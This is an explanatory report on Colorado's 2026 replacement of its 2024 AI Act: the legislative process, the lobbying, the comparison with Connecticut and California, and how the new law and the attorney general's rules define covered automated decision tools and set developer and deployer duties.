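Polis announced that the group had reached "unanimous agreement". The vote was unanimous, but members were less enthusiastic than his announcement suggested. The Colorado Technology Association said it had voted to move the draft forward on the basis of "targeted revisions". Representative Titone said the yes votes came with "many caveats" and doubted that a similar bill could pass without significant changes. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that even members of the group said the proposal needed more work.

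Labour and civic organisations responded by forming a coalition, the People's Alliance for Responsible Technology, to demand more transparency and accountability from technology companies. When the bill appeared, the coalition said it was "cautiously optimistic".

Rodriguez introduced Senate Bill 189 on 1 May, with the session due to end on 13 May. It was not the bill he had hoped for, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026). He had wanted developers to test their algorithms for discrimination. On the Colorado Chamber's podcast, he described the bill as "more just like a notice bill".

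Rodriguez's main change was to the cure period. He compared the group's version to a "get-out-of-jail-free card", as Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026) reports. His bill cut the period from 90 days to 60, ended it in 2030, and let the attorney general skip it for businesses that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. He argued that by 2030, companies that build this technology should know whether they are giving a disclosure.

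Colorado Newsline describes this as the only exception in a bill otherwise "virtually identical" to the March draft, but there may have been another. According to The Sum & Substance, the draft did not limit the contract terms that developers and deployers could agree on. The introduced bill cancels any clause that makes one of them cover the other's liability for its own discrimination. Such clauses are common in software contracts, and a large developer could have used one to shift liability for its share of the fault to a small customer. Either Rodriguez's bill added this rule or the March report left it out.

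At the bill's first hearing, Rodriguez presented it as a response to the Trump administration's decision to take a different direction on AI. On the podcast, he said that he had not written it to meet federal concerns and that xAI's lawsuit had no merit. His two accounts of Washington's influence are compatible if he means that federal hostility made a strong law harder to pass but did not determine particular clauses. That reading also fits the dates, since the group had settled most of the clauses before the lawsuit.

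### The hearing on 5 May

Nobody testified against this revision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) lists 12 witnesses in favour, 10 who wanted amendments and one, Abramson, who was neutral. Exactly a year earlier, none of the nine witnesses had supported Rodriguez's first attempt at a revision.

An unusual mix of organizations supported the bill, including the Colorado Technology Association, the Colorado Hospital Association, the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado, the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition and the Colorado Education Association, which represents teachers. Fox, who had sat in the working group, also supported the bill and warned legislators that changes outside the group's agreement "may disrupt the balance and compromise that has been created".

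The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026) reports that Furman testified for the bill and quotes her saying that the group had "found the balance" between businesses and consumers. The official summary lists the chamber as seeking amendments. Both accounts can be right, because "amend" is a formal position that often means support with conditions.

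Labour organisations had much larger objections. Jade Kelly, president of the communications workers' union CWA Local 7799, wanted to remove the cure period, arguing that it would strip workers and consumers of a main protection against discrimination. The Colorado AFL-CIO agreed. Its communications director, Robert Lindgren, said workers would be less protected without the risk analyses, impact assessments and annual reports in the 2024 Act. Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute asked that developers and deployers carry out yearly audits and publish or report the results.

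Jed Brown, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, wanted to let individuals sue. He predicted that people would bring far more complaints than the attorney general's office could handle. Business leaders had fought hard to keep private lawsuits out of the bill.

Technology groups asked for smaller changes. Andrew Wood of TechNet, an industry association, feared that explaining an adverse decision could force companies to reveal proprietary information. He wanted deployers to disclose the categories of personal data they had used rather than its types and sources. Cameron Onumah of the American Innovators Network wanted a permanent cure period. He called it a "critical Band-Aid", especially for small developers whose much larger customers would use their products.

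Neither Wood nor Lindgren appears on the official list of speakers, so they may have sent their comments in writing. The list includes Consumer Reports, the workers' rights group Towards Justice and the Consumer Data Industry Association, which represents credit bureaus, all asking for amendments. It includes no bank or bankers' association.

Almost none of these requests succeeded. The cure period remained temporary, although the unions wanted it removed and the American Innovators Network wanted it made permanent. The bill still did not provide for audits or private lawsuits, and the Senate kept the requirement to disclose the sources of personal data, which TechNet had wanted to cut. Because the requests conflicted, the safest course for Rodriguez was to leave the group's agreement unchanged. The committee approved the bill 5 to 0.

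The same day, it also unanimously backed House Bill 1263, which became the Chatbot Safety Act. Several groups of parents protested that the bill would protect technology companies from lawsuits more than it would protect teenagers from the companies' chatbots.

### Amendments, votes and signature

The bill passed both chambers eight days after Rodriguez introduced it. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) gives the votes:

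- **5 May:** Senate Business, Labor and Technology Committee, 5 to 0
- **6 May:** Senate Appropriations Committee, 7 to 0
- **7 May:** full Senate, 34 to 1
- **8 May:** House Judiciary Committee, 11 to 0, and House Appropriations Committee, 10 to 1
- **9 May:** full House, 57 to 6
- **12 May:** Senate accepts the House's amendment, 34 to 1

The Senate adopted five amendments, which together changed the bill modestly. The most important one changed when the duties begin. The bill as introduced gave a date only for developers' duties, so deployers' duties would apparently have begun as soon as Polis signed it. The amended version starts both on 1 January 2027 and lets the attorney general begin writing the required rules immediately.

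Read literally, this fix also postponed the repeal of the 2024 Act until January, which would have let the old law take effect on 30 June and apply for six months. The House Judiciary Committee made the only later amendment. The legislature's website gives 14 May 2026 as the enacted law's effective date, so the committee may have closed the gap.

The Senate also changed several references in the liability section from "other law" to "existing law", which may have been meant to reassure businesses that the bill would not allow new kinds of claims. It added $46,190 for the attorney general's department in the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is a small sum for the only office that enforces the rules on hiring, lending, housing and other decisions across the state, and it somewhat supports Brown's warning. But the department can also use its other staff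 and money, and the duties are not in force for the first half of that budget year.

Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican from Woodland Park, sponsored the new bill. In February, while legislators were considering a bill to decriminalise sex work, he had joked that Colorado was replacing its AI industry with prostitution. Titone, who had taken her name off the 2025 delay bill in protest, also sponsored the new AI bill.

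Some legislators who voted for Colorado's bill were unhappy with it. One said they voted yes "because some regulation is better than none" but that Coloradans deserved much stronger protection, according to The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* (2026).

Polis signed the bill on 14 May, the day after the session ended. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) quotes Rodriguez as saying of the 2024 Act, "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time." Senate President James Coleman, the bill's other main Senate sponsor, said he had applied for a job under the name Rashad and heard nothing, then applied for the same job two weeks later under the name James and got it.

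### How much did lobbying matter?

Rodriguez blamed company spending for the loss of his original law. He gave the Senate committee no figure, but said legislators "could have probably built a wing here at the Capitol" with what companies had spent on the issue.

The best available count of lobbyists is from the special session of August 2025, not from work on the 2026 bill. Axios Denver found that more than 100 companies and organisations had hired about 150 lobbyists to influence Rodriguez's rewrite, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act*. Amazon, large health-care companies and a coalition of technology executives each hired several. Legislators considered four competing AI bills during the six-day session.

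The count of 150 covers everyone who hired a lobbyist on the bill, including health-care companies, so it doesn't show how many organisations wanted the same thing. It also counts people rather than dollars, so it cannot confirm Rodriguez's claim about spending. Some of the press attributed the whole count to the tech industry. Bzdek (2025), in *The big winner of the special session*, wrote that the industry had hired all 150 and that its lobbyists therefore outnumbered the state's 100 legislators by 50.

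Still, the delay that followed helped opponents of the 2024 Act. Oduro, who later testified on the 2026 bill, argued that it gave the industry another session to weaken the law or get it repealed (*In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power*, 2025), which is what happened. The working group that wrote the replacement was also the chamber's idea, and the chamber's president was a member.

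In February 2026, the software company Palantir announced that it was moving its headquarters from Denver to Miami. Business leaders at the May hearing blamed the 2024 Act for the move, although the law had not yet taken effect. According to The Gazette, Palantir had named Colorado's AI rules as a concern and compared them to the European Union's AI Act, but this does not show that the rules were why it left.

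Lobbying by technology companies does not fully explain the outcome in Colorado. Polis had disliked the 2024 Act since the day he signed it, and he could have vetoed a replacement that he considered too strict. School districts and hospitals, which a Democratic legislature can dismiss less easily than Amazon, also found the old law unworkable. Peetz said more businesses could now call the bill "slightly better than 205", which suggests that the business side did not feel it had won outright.

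### Connecticut's Senate Bill 5

Connecticut's legislature finished its bill on 1 May, the day Rodriguez introduced his. The General Law Committee had held a hearing on Senate Bill 5 on 4 March, and the Senate then revised it through Senate Amendment A. The bill reached a vote in the House, unlike both versions of Senate Bill 2.

Governor Lamont, who had opposed both of those bills, supported this one, probably in part because Senator Maroney had given up on a general framework for high-risk AI. A governor who thinks it is too early to regulate AI in general can still accept rules on hiring software or companion chatbots.

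But a narrower bill had not won over Lamont's administration in 2025, because it did not want Connecticut to be among the first states to act. That objection was harder to make by 2026. California had already passed laws on companion chatbots and frontier developers, and Texas and Utah were going ahead with their own AI rules despite the December 2025 order. Congress had also not passed the national rules that Lamont preferred.

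Maroney got more from this approach than he would have from the reduced 2025 bill. The new act covers frontier developers and AI-generated content, which Colorado's two 2026 laws do not cover.

Lamont signed Connecticut's bill on 27 May, according to the legislature's record, and announced the signing on 2 June. Other accounts date the signing as early as 11 May or as late as 2 June.

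## Which systems and decisions Colorado's new law covers

A business has duties under the ADMT Act only if it makes, sells or uses a "covered ADMT". Under the definitions in section 6-1-1701, whether a tool is covered depends on what the technology does, whether an exclusion applies, what kind of decision it contributes to, and how much its output matters to that decision. Most of the dispute since May has been about the last criterion, because a tool that meets all the others can still fall outside the Act if its output matters too little.

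### What counts as ADMT

Automated decision-making technology (ADMT) processes personal data and computes an output that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The output can be a prediction, a recommendation, a ranking, a score or "other information". The definition does not mention AI, so it covers a points formula that a bank's programmers wrote thirty years ago, which may not have counted as an AI system under the 2024 Act.

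The Colorado General Assembly excluded fourteen kinds of ordinary software by name, including calculators, databases, firewalls, spell-checkers and web hosting. Spreadsheets are excluded only if they use no machine learning and a person has to analyse them. Unlike most of the 2024 Act's exemptions, these exclusions do not lapse when the software becomes important to a decision. A vendor might therefore try to pass off a scoring product as a database, but the argument looks weak because the part that produces the score isn't the database.

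The definition also excludes a tool that an individual uses "solely" to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information "for human review of administrative processing". That last phrase makes little sense as written, and the "of" may be a slip for "or". The attorney general's office copied the phrase into its proposed rules without explaining it.

The law also doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy forbids using it for them. This addresses much of xAI's complaint that Grok counted as high-risk, since the company can now ban such uses in its terms and avoid selling Grok to recruiters.

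The case is harder if a recruiter ignores the ban and asks a chatbot to rank forty applicants. The exclusion doesn't apply if the technology is "intended by a person" for such a decision, and the recruiter is a person who intends that use. So the employer probably can't rely on the exclusion, although it could argue that only the seller's intention counts.

### Which decisions count

The output must contribute to a consequential decision. In the Act's main definition, this is a decision about a consumer's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation in one of seven domains:

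- enrolment in education or an education opportunity
- employment that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship
- the lease or purchase of a home in Colorado
- a financial or lending service
- insurance, including underwriting, pricing, coverage and claims
- health-care services
- essential government services and public benefits, including renewals

Legal services, which the 2024 Act covered, are no longer on the list. The employment wording seems to leave out most freelance and gig work, so a delivery app that drops a contractor probably has no duties under this Act unless the worker can show that the job was really employment. The person affected does not have to live in Colorado. A Texan who applies to rent a flat in Denver from a business operating there counts as a consumer.

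The attorney general's department filled in some details in August with a first draft of its rules. Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* defines a financial or lending service as credit, money transfers, deposit and checking accounts, check cashing or instalment plans, but not investment advice. The draft's examples include decisions a business might not think of as consequential, such as sending an overdue credit card debt to collections or passing someone over for promotion.

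The Act also covers decisions about price and other terms, but only where the difference is reasonably likely to limit, delay or effectively deny someone's access, or to "fundamentally alter" it. A loan at 8.1% instead of 8% would presumably not qualify. The department's examples suggest a fairly low threshold, however. In one, a landlord charges a tenant a $2,500 security deposit when other tenants have paid between $1,500 and $2,500 for a flat of the same size. The draft treats this as an adverse outcome that the landlord must explain, but it doesn't show how the extra money limits the tenant's access to the flat. Insurance may be different because the definition of that domain includes pricing, so an insurer's price could count under the main definition even if it keeps nobody from buying a policy.

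### Decisions the Act leaves out

The definition of a consequential decision has nine exclusions, but several remove very little. Routine scheduling, customer service triage, narrow procedural tasks and academic administration are excluded only if they don't materially influence a consequential decision, and in that case the Act wouldn't have covered them anyway.

The Act does not cover advertising, marketing, product recommendations, search or content moderation, whatever their effect. An employer that lets software choose who sees a job advertisement therefore owes no notice under the Act, even if the software shows it almost entirely to men. Existing discrimination law might still apply, but women who never saw the advertisement are unlikely to find out about it.

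The legislature also excluded cybersecurity, anti-money-laundering controls, sanctions compliance and fraud prevention. The fraud exclusion covers "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention", which goes well beyond the declined card payments that bankers had complained about. If a landlord's software wrongly flags an applicant's pay slip as forged, the landlord could argue that rejecting the applicant was such an activity. If a court agreed, the applicant would have no right under the Act to an explanation or a human review, even though a person could probably correct the mistake in minutes by checking the pay slip.

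### When an output materially influences a decision

Software materially influences a decision if its output is a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision and affects the outcome. In law, "de minimis" means too small to matter. The Act separately excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses.

The requirement that an output affect the outcome looks stricter than the 2024 Act, which only required the output to be capable of altering the decision. But under the new definition, ways of affecting the outcome include ranking, scoring and "otherwise meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made". It isn't clear whether a ranking is covered if it changes how a recruiter works through applications but not who gets the job. The legislature left that question to the attorney general, who has express power to adopt presumptions, examples and objective indicators.

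Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), which accompanied the August draft, set out two standards and asked the public to choose between them. Both contained the same presumption. The state would presume that a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output had materially influenced a decision if three things were true:

- The output was about the person concerned.
- The decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision, or it screened the information that the decision-maker saw.
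- It was consistent with the outcome.

The standards differed on what "de minimis" means and on how a business could rebut the presumption.

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| An output is de minimis if | its impact was trifling, trivial or incidental | it was not a substantial factor |
| If other factors mattered more | the output can still count | the output may be de minimis if independent factors played a significantly larger role |
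| Evidence for the business | the decision-maker recorded a judgment before seeing the output, never saw it, decided against it, or applied a documented cut-off such as minimum grades | the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome, understood it, and had authority to decide |

Suppose a recruiter sees that the software has given a nurse 38 points out of 100, reads her application and references, and rejects her. Under Standard 1, the hospital would need other persuasive evidence of independent judgment, because the recruiter saw the score first and then agreed with it. Under Standard 2, the hospital can show that the recruiter read the references, understood the job and could have invited the nurse to an interview despite the score. This evidence shows that the recruiter was able to decide without the score, but the 38 may still have tipped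 the decision.

Standard 2 also gives "de minimis" a broader meaning than the statute's wording readily supports. If interviews count for 80% of a decision and a score for 20%, a business could call the score de minimis because the interviews played a significantly larger role, even though 20% is hardly trifling. A court might find this hard to reconcile with an Act that covers every factor above the de minimis level.

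Financial firms preferred Standard 2. SIFMA (2026), the securities industry association, asked the department to strengthen and adopt it. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, wanted the standard's list of rebuttal evidence to include fixed rules, such as those based on a minimum credit score or a recent bankruptcy.

The interim draft of 6 October gave them most of what they wanted. According to Crenshaw (2026), who wrote to the department for the US Chamber of Commerce, the draft adopted Standard 2. It put the definition of a de minimis factor in Rule 2.2, the presumption in Rule 6.1(A) and the rebuttal evidence in Rule 6.1(B). That evidence now included consistently applied cut-offs. Consumer groups were less happy. Kara Williams of EPIC testified on 26 October that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

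### The argument over the presumption

The Chamber supported the choice of Standard 2 but wanted the department to remove the condition that an output be consistent with the outcome. Crenshaw argued that this condition "conflates correlation with causation". If software recommends rejecting an applicant for a nursing post who has no nursing licence, any competent recruiter would do the same unaided, but the state would presume that the software affected the outcome because the two agree. Recruiters will agree with accurate software more often than with bad software, which is why the Chamber said the condition penalises accuracy. The Chamber also argued that the presumption contradicts the statute, which requires an output to affect the outcome and not merely match it, and that it gives businesses less reason to have people review decisions.

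The Chamber is right that a reviewer's agreement with the software doesn't prove that the software influenced the decision. But the presumption arises only when all three conditions hold, so the agreement condition helps businesses by ruling out the presumption whenever a reviewer overrules the software. Deleting that condition alone would widen the presumption. The Chamber wanted to replace it with other tests, including whether the reviewer had expertise and authority and whether other information played a significantly larger role.

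The main argument for a presumption is that the employer holds the evidence. A rejected applicant can't tell whether a recruiter glanced at a score or relied on it, and the attorney general can find out only by investigating, but the employer can keep a record. People also tend to defer to a computer's number without noticing, so even a recruiter's honest memory of deciding for herself is weak evidence. Without a presumption, a business might escape the Act by having an employee approve each output, and few scoring tools would remain covered.

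The statute lets the attorney general adopt presumptions, so the Chamber's legal argument can succeed only against this particular presumption. The Chamber's claim about penalties also seems exaggerated. A business that fails to rebut the presumption has to give notices and handle requests from the people it turned down, but it doesn't have to stop using an accurate tool. Because a careful, recorded human review is the main way to rebut the presumption, the rule gives businesses a reason to carry one out.

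Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the attorney general adopted the final rules on 19 November. The presumption is now in Rule 6.2, which Staney quotes as applying to a rank, score, classification or recommendation that is "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process". To rebut it, an employer needs evidence of the other information the decision-maker considered, the time available for the decision and the person's power to overrule the software.

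Staney says the presumption arises as soon as a recruiter sees the score, and doesn't mention a requirement that the score agree with the outcome. If the department did drop that requirement, a business whose recruiter overruled the software would now have to prove that the score had not mattered, which the Chamber surely did not want.

### How California draws the line

California's rules on automated decisions, which also apply from 1 January 2027, cover far fewer tools than Colorado's law. To be covered, a tool must "substantially replace" human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). A tool does not meet this test if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) complained in July that Colorado's threshold was "significantly lower"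 and asked for a presumption that general-purpose tools fall outside the Act when a human keeps full authority over the decision.

Standard 2 brought Colorado closer to California because both states' rules rely on similar facts about the reviewer. But a Colorado business must use those facts to overcome a presumption against it, while a California business that can establish them is not covered by the rules.

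California also exempts smaller businesses. Its rules apply only to companies that have more than about $28 million in annual revenue, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado's Act applies to nonprofits as well and has no size threshold, so a landlord with three flats who relies on a tenant-screening score has to comply. The Act drops the 2024 Act's small-business exemption, along with most of the paperwork that exemption covered.

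### Insurers, health care and schools

Read literally, the ADMT Act treats any insurer "subject to" Colorado's rules on insurance algorithms as complying with the Act, even if the insurer breaks those rules. The insurance commissioner would have to handle any violations. Insurers not subject to those rules must give customers the explanation that the Act requires for an adverse decision.

The exemption for organisations under the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, extends to their contractors, so a company that runs a hospital's software for scoring patients is also outside the main duties. A health-care provider is exempt only if it operates from a location in Colorado, so a telehealth company in another state that treats patients in Denver would have to follow the full rules. HIPAA also covers most health insurers. Together, the provisions for insurers and health organisations remove much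 of two of the seven domains.

The main duties do not apply to medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees, such as software that reads brain scans for signs of a stroke. They also do not apply to research that drug and device makers conduct under the agency's supervision.

Schools have no comparable exemption. Those covered by the federal student records law can use their existing procedures, but they must still tell students when software materially influenced an adverse decision. In one of the Colorado Department of Law's August examples, a system analyses a student's income, bank statements and grades, then awards half tuition, worth $16,850 in the first year. The school must explain the decision because the student could have received more. A private high school not covered by the student records law must follow the ordinary rules. So must any school that uses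 software to choose teachers, because schools can use their existing procedures only for decisions about education.

### A résumé ranker

The hospital's software for scoring job applicants clearly meets most of the test for coverage. It computes a score from personal data, hiring is a covered domain, no exclusion applies, and the health-care exemption does not cover employment. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) told employers to expect coverage for any tool that ranks or scores people, whichever standard Colorado adopted, because both standards included the presumption.

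The hospital might still be able to rebut the presumption for some applicants but not others. The August draft describes an employer whose software selects 10 of 87 applicants for interview. If nobody reads the other 77 applications, the employer has no independent review to offer as evidence, and the software plainly affected the outcome. If managers then hire one of the ten based almost entirely on the interviews, the software's score would have played a much smaller part in the other nine rejections than in the first 77.

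This doesn't help the hospital much, because it has to give notice before using the ranker and can't know then how closely the recruiter will follow the score. The safest course is to treat the ranker as covered for everyone.

A hospital might instead ask a staffing agency to run the software and send over a shortlist. The August draft defines "deploy" as making use of covered ADMT in a way that materially influences a decision, so the hospital could be a deployer without running the software itself. The department asked the public whether the agency or the employer should have a deployer's duties, and whether the answer changes if only the agency deals with the applicants.

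### A fixed credit-score cut-off

Suppose a lender programs its system to refuse anyone with a credit score below 620. The statute's definition of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) requires only computation from personal data, which includes a simple comparison of two numbers. Lending is a covered domain, and the cut-off affects the outcome. The Chamber asked the department to confirm that such rules are not ADMT because they "exercise no discretion of their own", but the statute does not mention discretion.

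The lender's better argument is that its own policy decided the application. AFSA argued that in automated lending, a documented rule applied to everyone often governs the outcome, and the October draft accepted such rules as evidence against the presumption. This argument works well for a bankruptcy, which no scoring model produced, but less well for a credit score, because a model calculated the score and so determined which side of 620 the applicant fell on. If the model had counted somebody else's old debt, calling the cut-off a human policy would leave out the cause of the refusal.

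The department's own examples suggested that the Act covers such cut-offs. The August draft treats a shop's system as covered ADMT when it refuses a customer a store card because her credit score is below the threshold. In October the Chamber complained that some of the interim draft's examples were still inconsistent with the draft's list of rebuttal evidence. A lender would be unwise to assume that its cut-off is outside the Act, especially since it can usually add the information Colorado requires to its federal notice.

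### A meeting summariser

If a manager uses software solely to summarise a recorded job interview, the software isn't automated decision-making technology (ADMT), even though it processes personal data and the hiring panel uses the summary in choosing a candidate. The panel's decision is probably excluded as well, because the software produced no score, ranking or recommendation.

That changes if the summary adds that the candidate "lacked enthusiasm" or would be a poor fit. Both of the department's August standards define an inference as any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion that the technology reaches, and either remark would qualify. Many summarising tools can produce such comments on request, so an employer that wants to stay outside the Act would need to stop its managers asking for them. Even a plain summary can lose a candidate the job by leaving out her best answer,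 and the Act would not require anyone to tell her that software had written the summary.

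## What Colorado developers and deployers must do before a decision

Before a landlord in Denver uses software to score rental applicants, the software's developer must give the landlord documentation about it, and the landlord must tell applicants that it uses such software. Neither has to test the software for discrimination, so what the landlord learns depends on what the developer already knows. Applicants learn very little at this stage.

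### The developer's documents

Colorado's law requires developers to make five things available to each deployer, in a form the deployer can reasonably understand. Developers probably don't have to send them, so a page in a customer portal should be enough if deployers can find it.

One is a general statement of the software's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses. A tenant-screening company might write that its score predicts missed rent among new applicants, and that landlords shouldn't use it to decide which tenants to evict. Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft of the rules, the company would have to name the types of consequential decision the software is and isn't suitable for. The statement may matter in court, because a developer is generally not at fault for a use it never intended, documented or sold.

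The developer must also describe the categories of data it trained the software on, "to the extent known". A line such as "eviction records and credit reports" might satisfy the statute. The draft called for enough detail to give deployers a meaningful understanding of the data, including whether it would count as sensitive or biometric under Colorado's privacy law. That law treats data about health, religion and ethnic origin as sensitive. If the product is built on a large language model, knowing that the training data includes sensitive data probably won't help a landlord much, since text from the web contains all three kinds.

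Developers must also disclose the software's known limitations, including known risks and circumstances in which it should not be used. A developer that has found its scores to be unreliable for people with no credit history must disclose this, but has nothing to disclose if it never checked. The 2024 Act would have required developers to explain how they had tested for bias, so a customer could at least have noticed a missing test.

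In its August notice, the Colorado Department of Law asked whether developers should have to disclose their tests, methods and results, and whether a developer that had done no testing should have to say so. Saying so would take almost no effort, and a landlord would learn a good deal from it. The department's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026) lists testing among the subjects of the rule on developers, but the August text of that rule did not mention it.

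The developer must also provide instructions for appropriate use, monitoring and, where applicable, meaningful human review. The draft suggested that the instructions explain how to collect aggregate data on the software's results and how to identify the main factors behind a particular score. A landlord who followed them might find that the software turns down disabled applicants more often than others. But the Act doesn't require deployers to read or follow the instructions. The department asked commenters which information deployers were most likely to read, which suggests it also doubted that deployers would read everything.

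Finally, the developer must supply whatever the landlord reasonably needs for its own notices and disclosures. An applicant who is refused can ask the landlord for the software's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. The landlord has to provide these details only to the extent that the developer has supplied the necessary information.

The October draft put more of this burden on the landlord by presuming that a deployer knows where its vendor's data came from. Crenshaw, for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that businesses making many decisions might be unable to trace every source. If the final rules keep the presumption, landlords will want their contracts to require vendors to identify those sources.

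Developers can withhold trade secrets and information that other laws protect. If they withhold something a deployer needs for its disclosures, they must tell the deployer that they have done so. The stricter August draft would have required developers to cite their legal authority for withholding anything. If the reason was a trade secret, they would also have had to convey the information the Act requires in another way rather than leave it out.

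### Updates

After the sale, a developer must still notify each deployer of material updates, changes to the software's intended use or limitations, and changes in how it reduces risks. An update is material if the developer knows, or reasonably should know, that it is likely to have a material effect on the software's relevant outputs or performance, or on its stated intended use. For example, if a tenant-screening company starts giving old evictions twice as much weight, it must tell the landlords who use its software. It doesn't have to report cosmetic changes or minor bug fixes.

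The "should know" test is stricter than the one for limitations, which covers only what the developer actually knows. But the deadline is looser. The developer has "a reasonable time" to give notice and can do so after the update, so a landlord could score applicants with the new version for some time without knowing it had changed.

Public release notes are enough if the developer tells each deployer directly that it has published them, for example by emailing a link. Developers must keep version numbers, changelogs, documentation and update notices for at least three years after creating them.

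### Who counts as a developer

A business that makes, sells or licenses covered ADMT in Colorado is a developer. A business is also a developer if it makes a component for use in covered ADMT, or if it deliberately modifies a system in a way that materially changes its use and makes it covered ADMT. For example, a company becomes a developer if it takes software that sorts customer complaints and sells it for rating job applicants.

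Retraining a tenant-screening model on new data may change who gets an apartment, but it doesn't change the model's use. A vendor that retrains the model may have to send a notice of a material update, but apparently nobody has to document the result if a landlord retrains it.

The Act also exempts businesses that build systems for their own use. A large property company can develop a screening tool and share it with affiliates without being a developer, as long as nobody else uses it for consequential decisions. The company still has a deployer's duties towards applicants, but it doesn't have to write the documents that a vendor would give a landlord. Researchers are also exempt if they don't use the system to make consequential decisions in their research.

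Two other exemptions protect companies near the start of a supply chain. A company is not the developer if an unaffiliated business later changes what the company's system is used for, or if somebody builds the company's component into covered ADMT without the company's actual knowledge. *Letter to Colorado AG on ADMT Rulemaking* (2026), from the securities industry group SIFMA, asks the department to confirm that the duties apply to whoever designs, trains or sells the system, presumably to protect financial firms that only buy one.

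### From a general model to a rental application

Suppose a company sells access to a general language model. A vendor uses the model to score rental applicants out of 100 based on their bank statements and references, and a landlord rejects anyone who scores below 60. The vendor is plainly a developer, so it must give the landlord all five kinds of information and notice of material updates. The landlord is the deployer and must give applicants a notice.

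Whether the model company is a developer depends on what it knew and agreed to. If it sold access on standard terms and never learned about the screening product, it is not a developer. If it signed a contract to supply a model for tenant screening, it probably is. A company that forbids such uses but discovers the product on the vendor's website is a harder case. It then has actual knowledge, but it could argue that it never intended or marketed its model for screening and that the vendor changed the model's use. An actual-knowledge test also gives model companies a reason not to ask customers what they are building, even though asking is a good way to catch misuse.

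Even a model company that counts as a developer may have very few duties under the Act. The Act requires a developer to provide documents to each deployer of covered ADMT "developed by the developer", and the model company didn't develop the screening product. The Act also doesn't require the model company to give the vendor anything, although the vendor may need its help to describe the training data.

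The department tried to fill this gap with a new category, the "midstream developer," which the law firm blog Byte Back (2026) points out isn't in the statute. A midstream developer builds covered ADMT into its own covered product and supplies that product to others. Under the August draft, it would have to make reasonable efforts to obtain the original developer's documents and pass them on. The department's example resembles a case in which a company builds an application on other firms' language models and sells it to customers, who add their own data.

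This would help the landlord, who might learn from the documents that the model company tells customers not to use its model for housing decisions. But the draft put the duty on the vendor without giving the vendor any new power to make the model company cooperate. If the model company isn't a developer, it may have no such documents to pass on. The draft can also be read as applying only when the next business "further configures" the product, which would leave out a landlord who uses it as delivered. It also cited the wrong section of the Act for the developer's documents. The department may have corrected some of this in the October draft or the final rules.

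Many screening companies run the software themselves and send the landlord only a score or a report. The landlord would probably still be the deployer, but the screening company would hold most of the data. The department asked whether these companies should have to help with requests to obtain or correct personal data, as "processors" must under the Colorado Privacy Act. A processor handles data on behalf of a "controller", which decides why and how to use it.

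NetChoice, a technology trade group, argued that this division closely matches the one between developers and deployers. The comparison works when a vendor only applies criteria the landlord chose, but it works less well when the vendor trains one model on millions of records and sells the same score to every landlord, because the vendor is then making most of the choices a controller would make.

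### The notice before use

A landlord must give a clear and conspicuous notice before the software materially influences its decision. The notice must state that the landlord "used or will use" covered ADMT in a consequential decision affecting the person, and explain how to get more information. The 2024 Act would also have required the landlord to describe the system and its purpose.

The landlord can post a prominent public notice instead of sending one to each applicant, as long as people can reasonably find it where they deal with the landlord, for example through a link or posting close to the transaction. A sign on the leasing office's front desk or a link beside the "apply" button should qualify, but a sentence in a privacy policy at the foot of the homepage probably would not. If people apply through a listings site, the landlord may have to put the notice there, since applicants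 might never visit the landlord's own site.

Where to put the notice is less clear when the person affected hasn't applied for anything, such as when an employer ranks its staff for promotion or a bank chooses which overdue debts to send to collections. The employer could use the staff intranet. The bank would probably need to use its app or monthly statements, because a customer behind on a credit card may have no reason to visit a branch.

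SIFMA asked for a rule requiring businesses to give the notice when or before they collect a person's data, as California does. Matching California's deadline would make it easier for businesses to use one notice in both states. The earlier deadline would also help applicants. Under Colorado's statute, a landlord could collect someone's bank statements and application fee before showing the notice, as long as the notice came before the landlord ran the software.

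### Languages, disabilities and records

Notices must be reasonably accessible to people with disabilities and people with limited English. For online notices, the August draft required deployers to follow recognised standards such as the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which cover, for example, whether a screen reader can read a page aloud. The draft also required notices to use plain language and be readable on a phone.

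The draft required notices in the languages a business ordinarily uses with the public. It didn't impose a fixed list of languages, which SIFMA had asked the department to avoid. A landlord who advertises in Spanish would need a Spanish notice, but one who does everything in English could apparently post only an English one, even in a neighbourhood where many applicants read only Spanish. That seems to fall short of the statute, which protects people with limited English whether or not the landlord usually accommodates them.

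For at least three years after each decision, including decisions to accept someone, deployers must keep the records they reasonably need to prove compliance. The developer's three years start when it creates a record, so a vendor that writes its documentation in January 2027 could delete it in January 2030. A landlord who relied on that documentation for a decision in December 2029 might need it until December 2032, so the landlord should keep a copy.

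A landlord who thinks a score has too little influence on a decision to be covered has no duty under the Act to keep records, but would need them to prove this to the attorney general.

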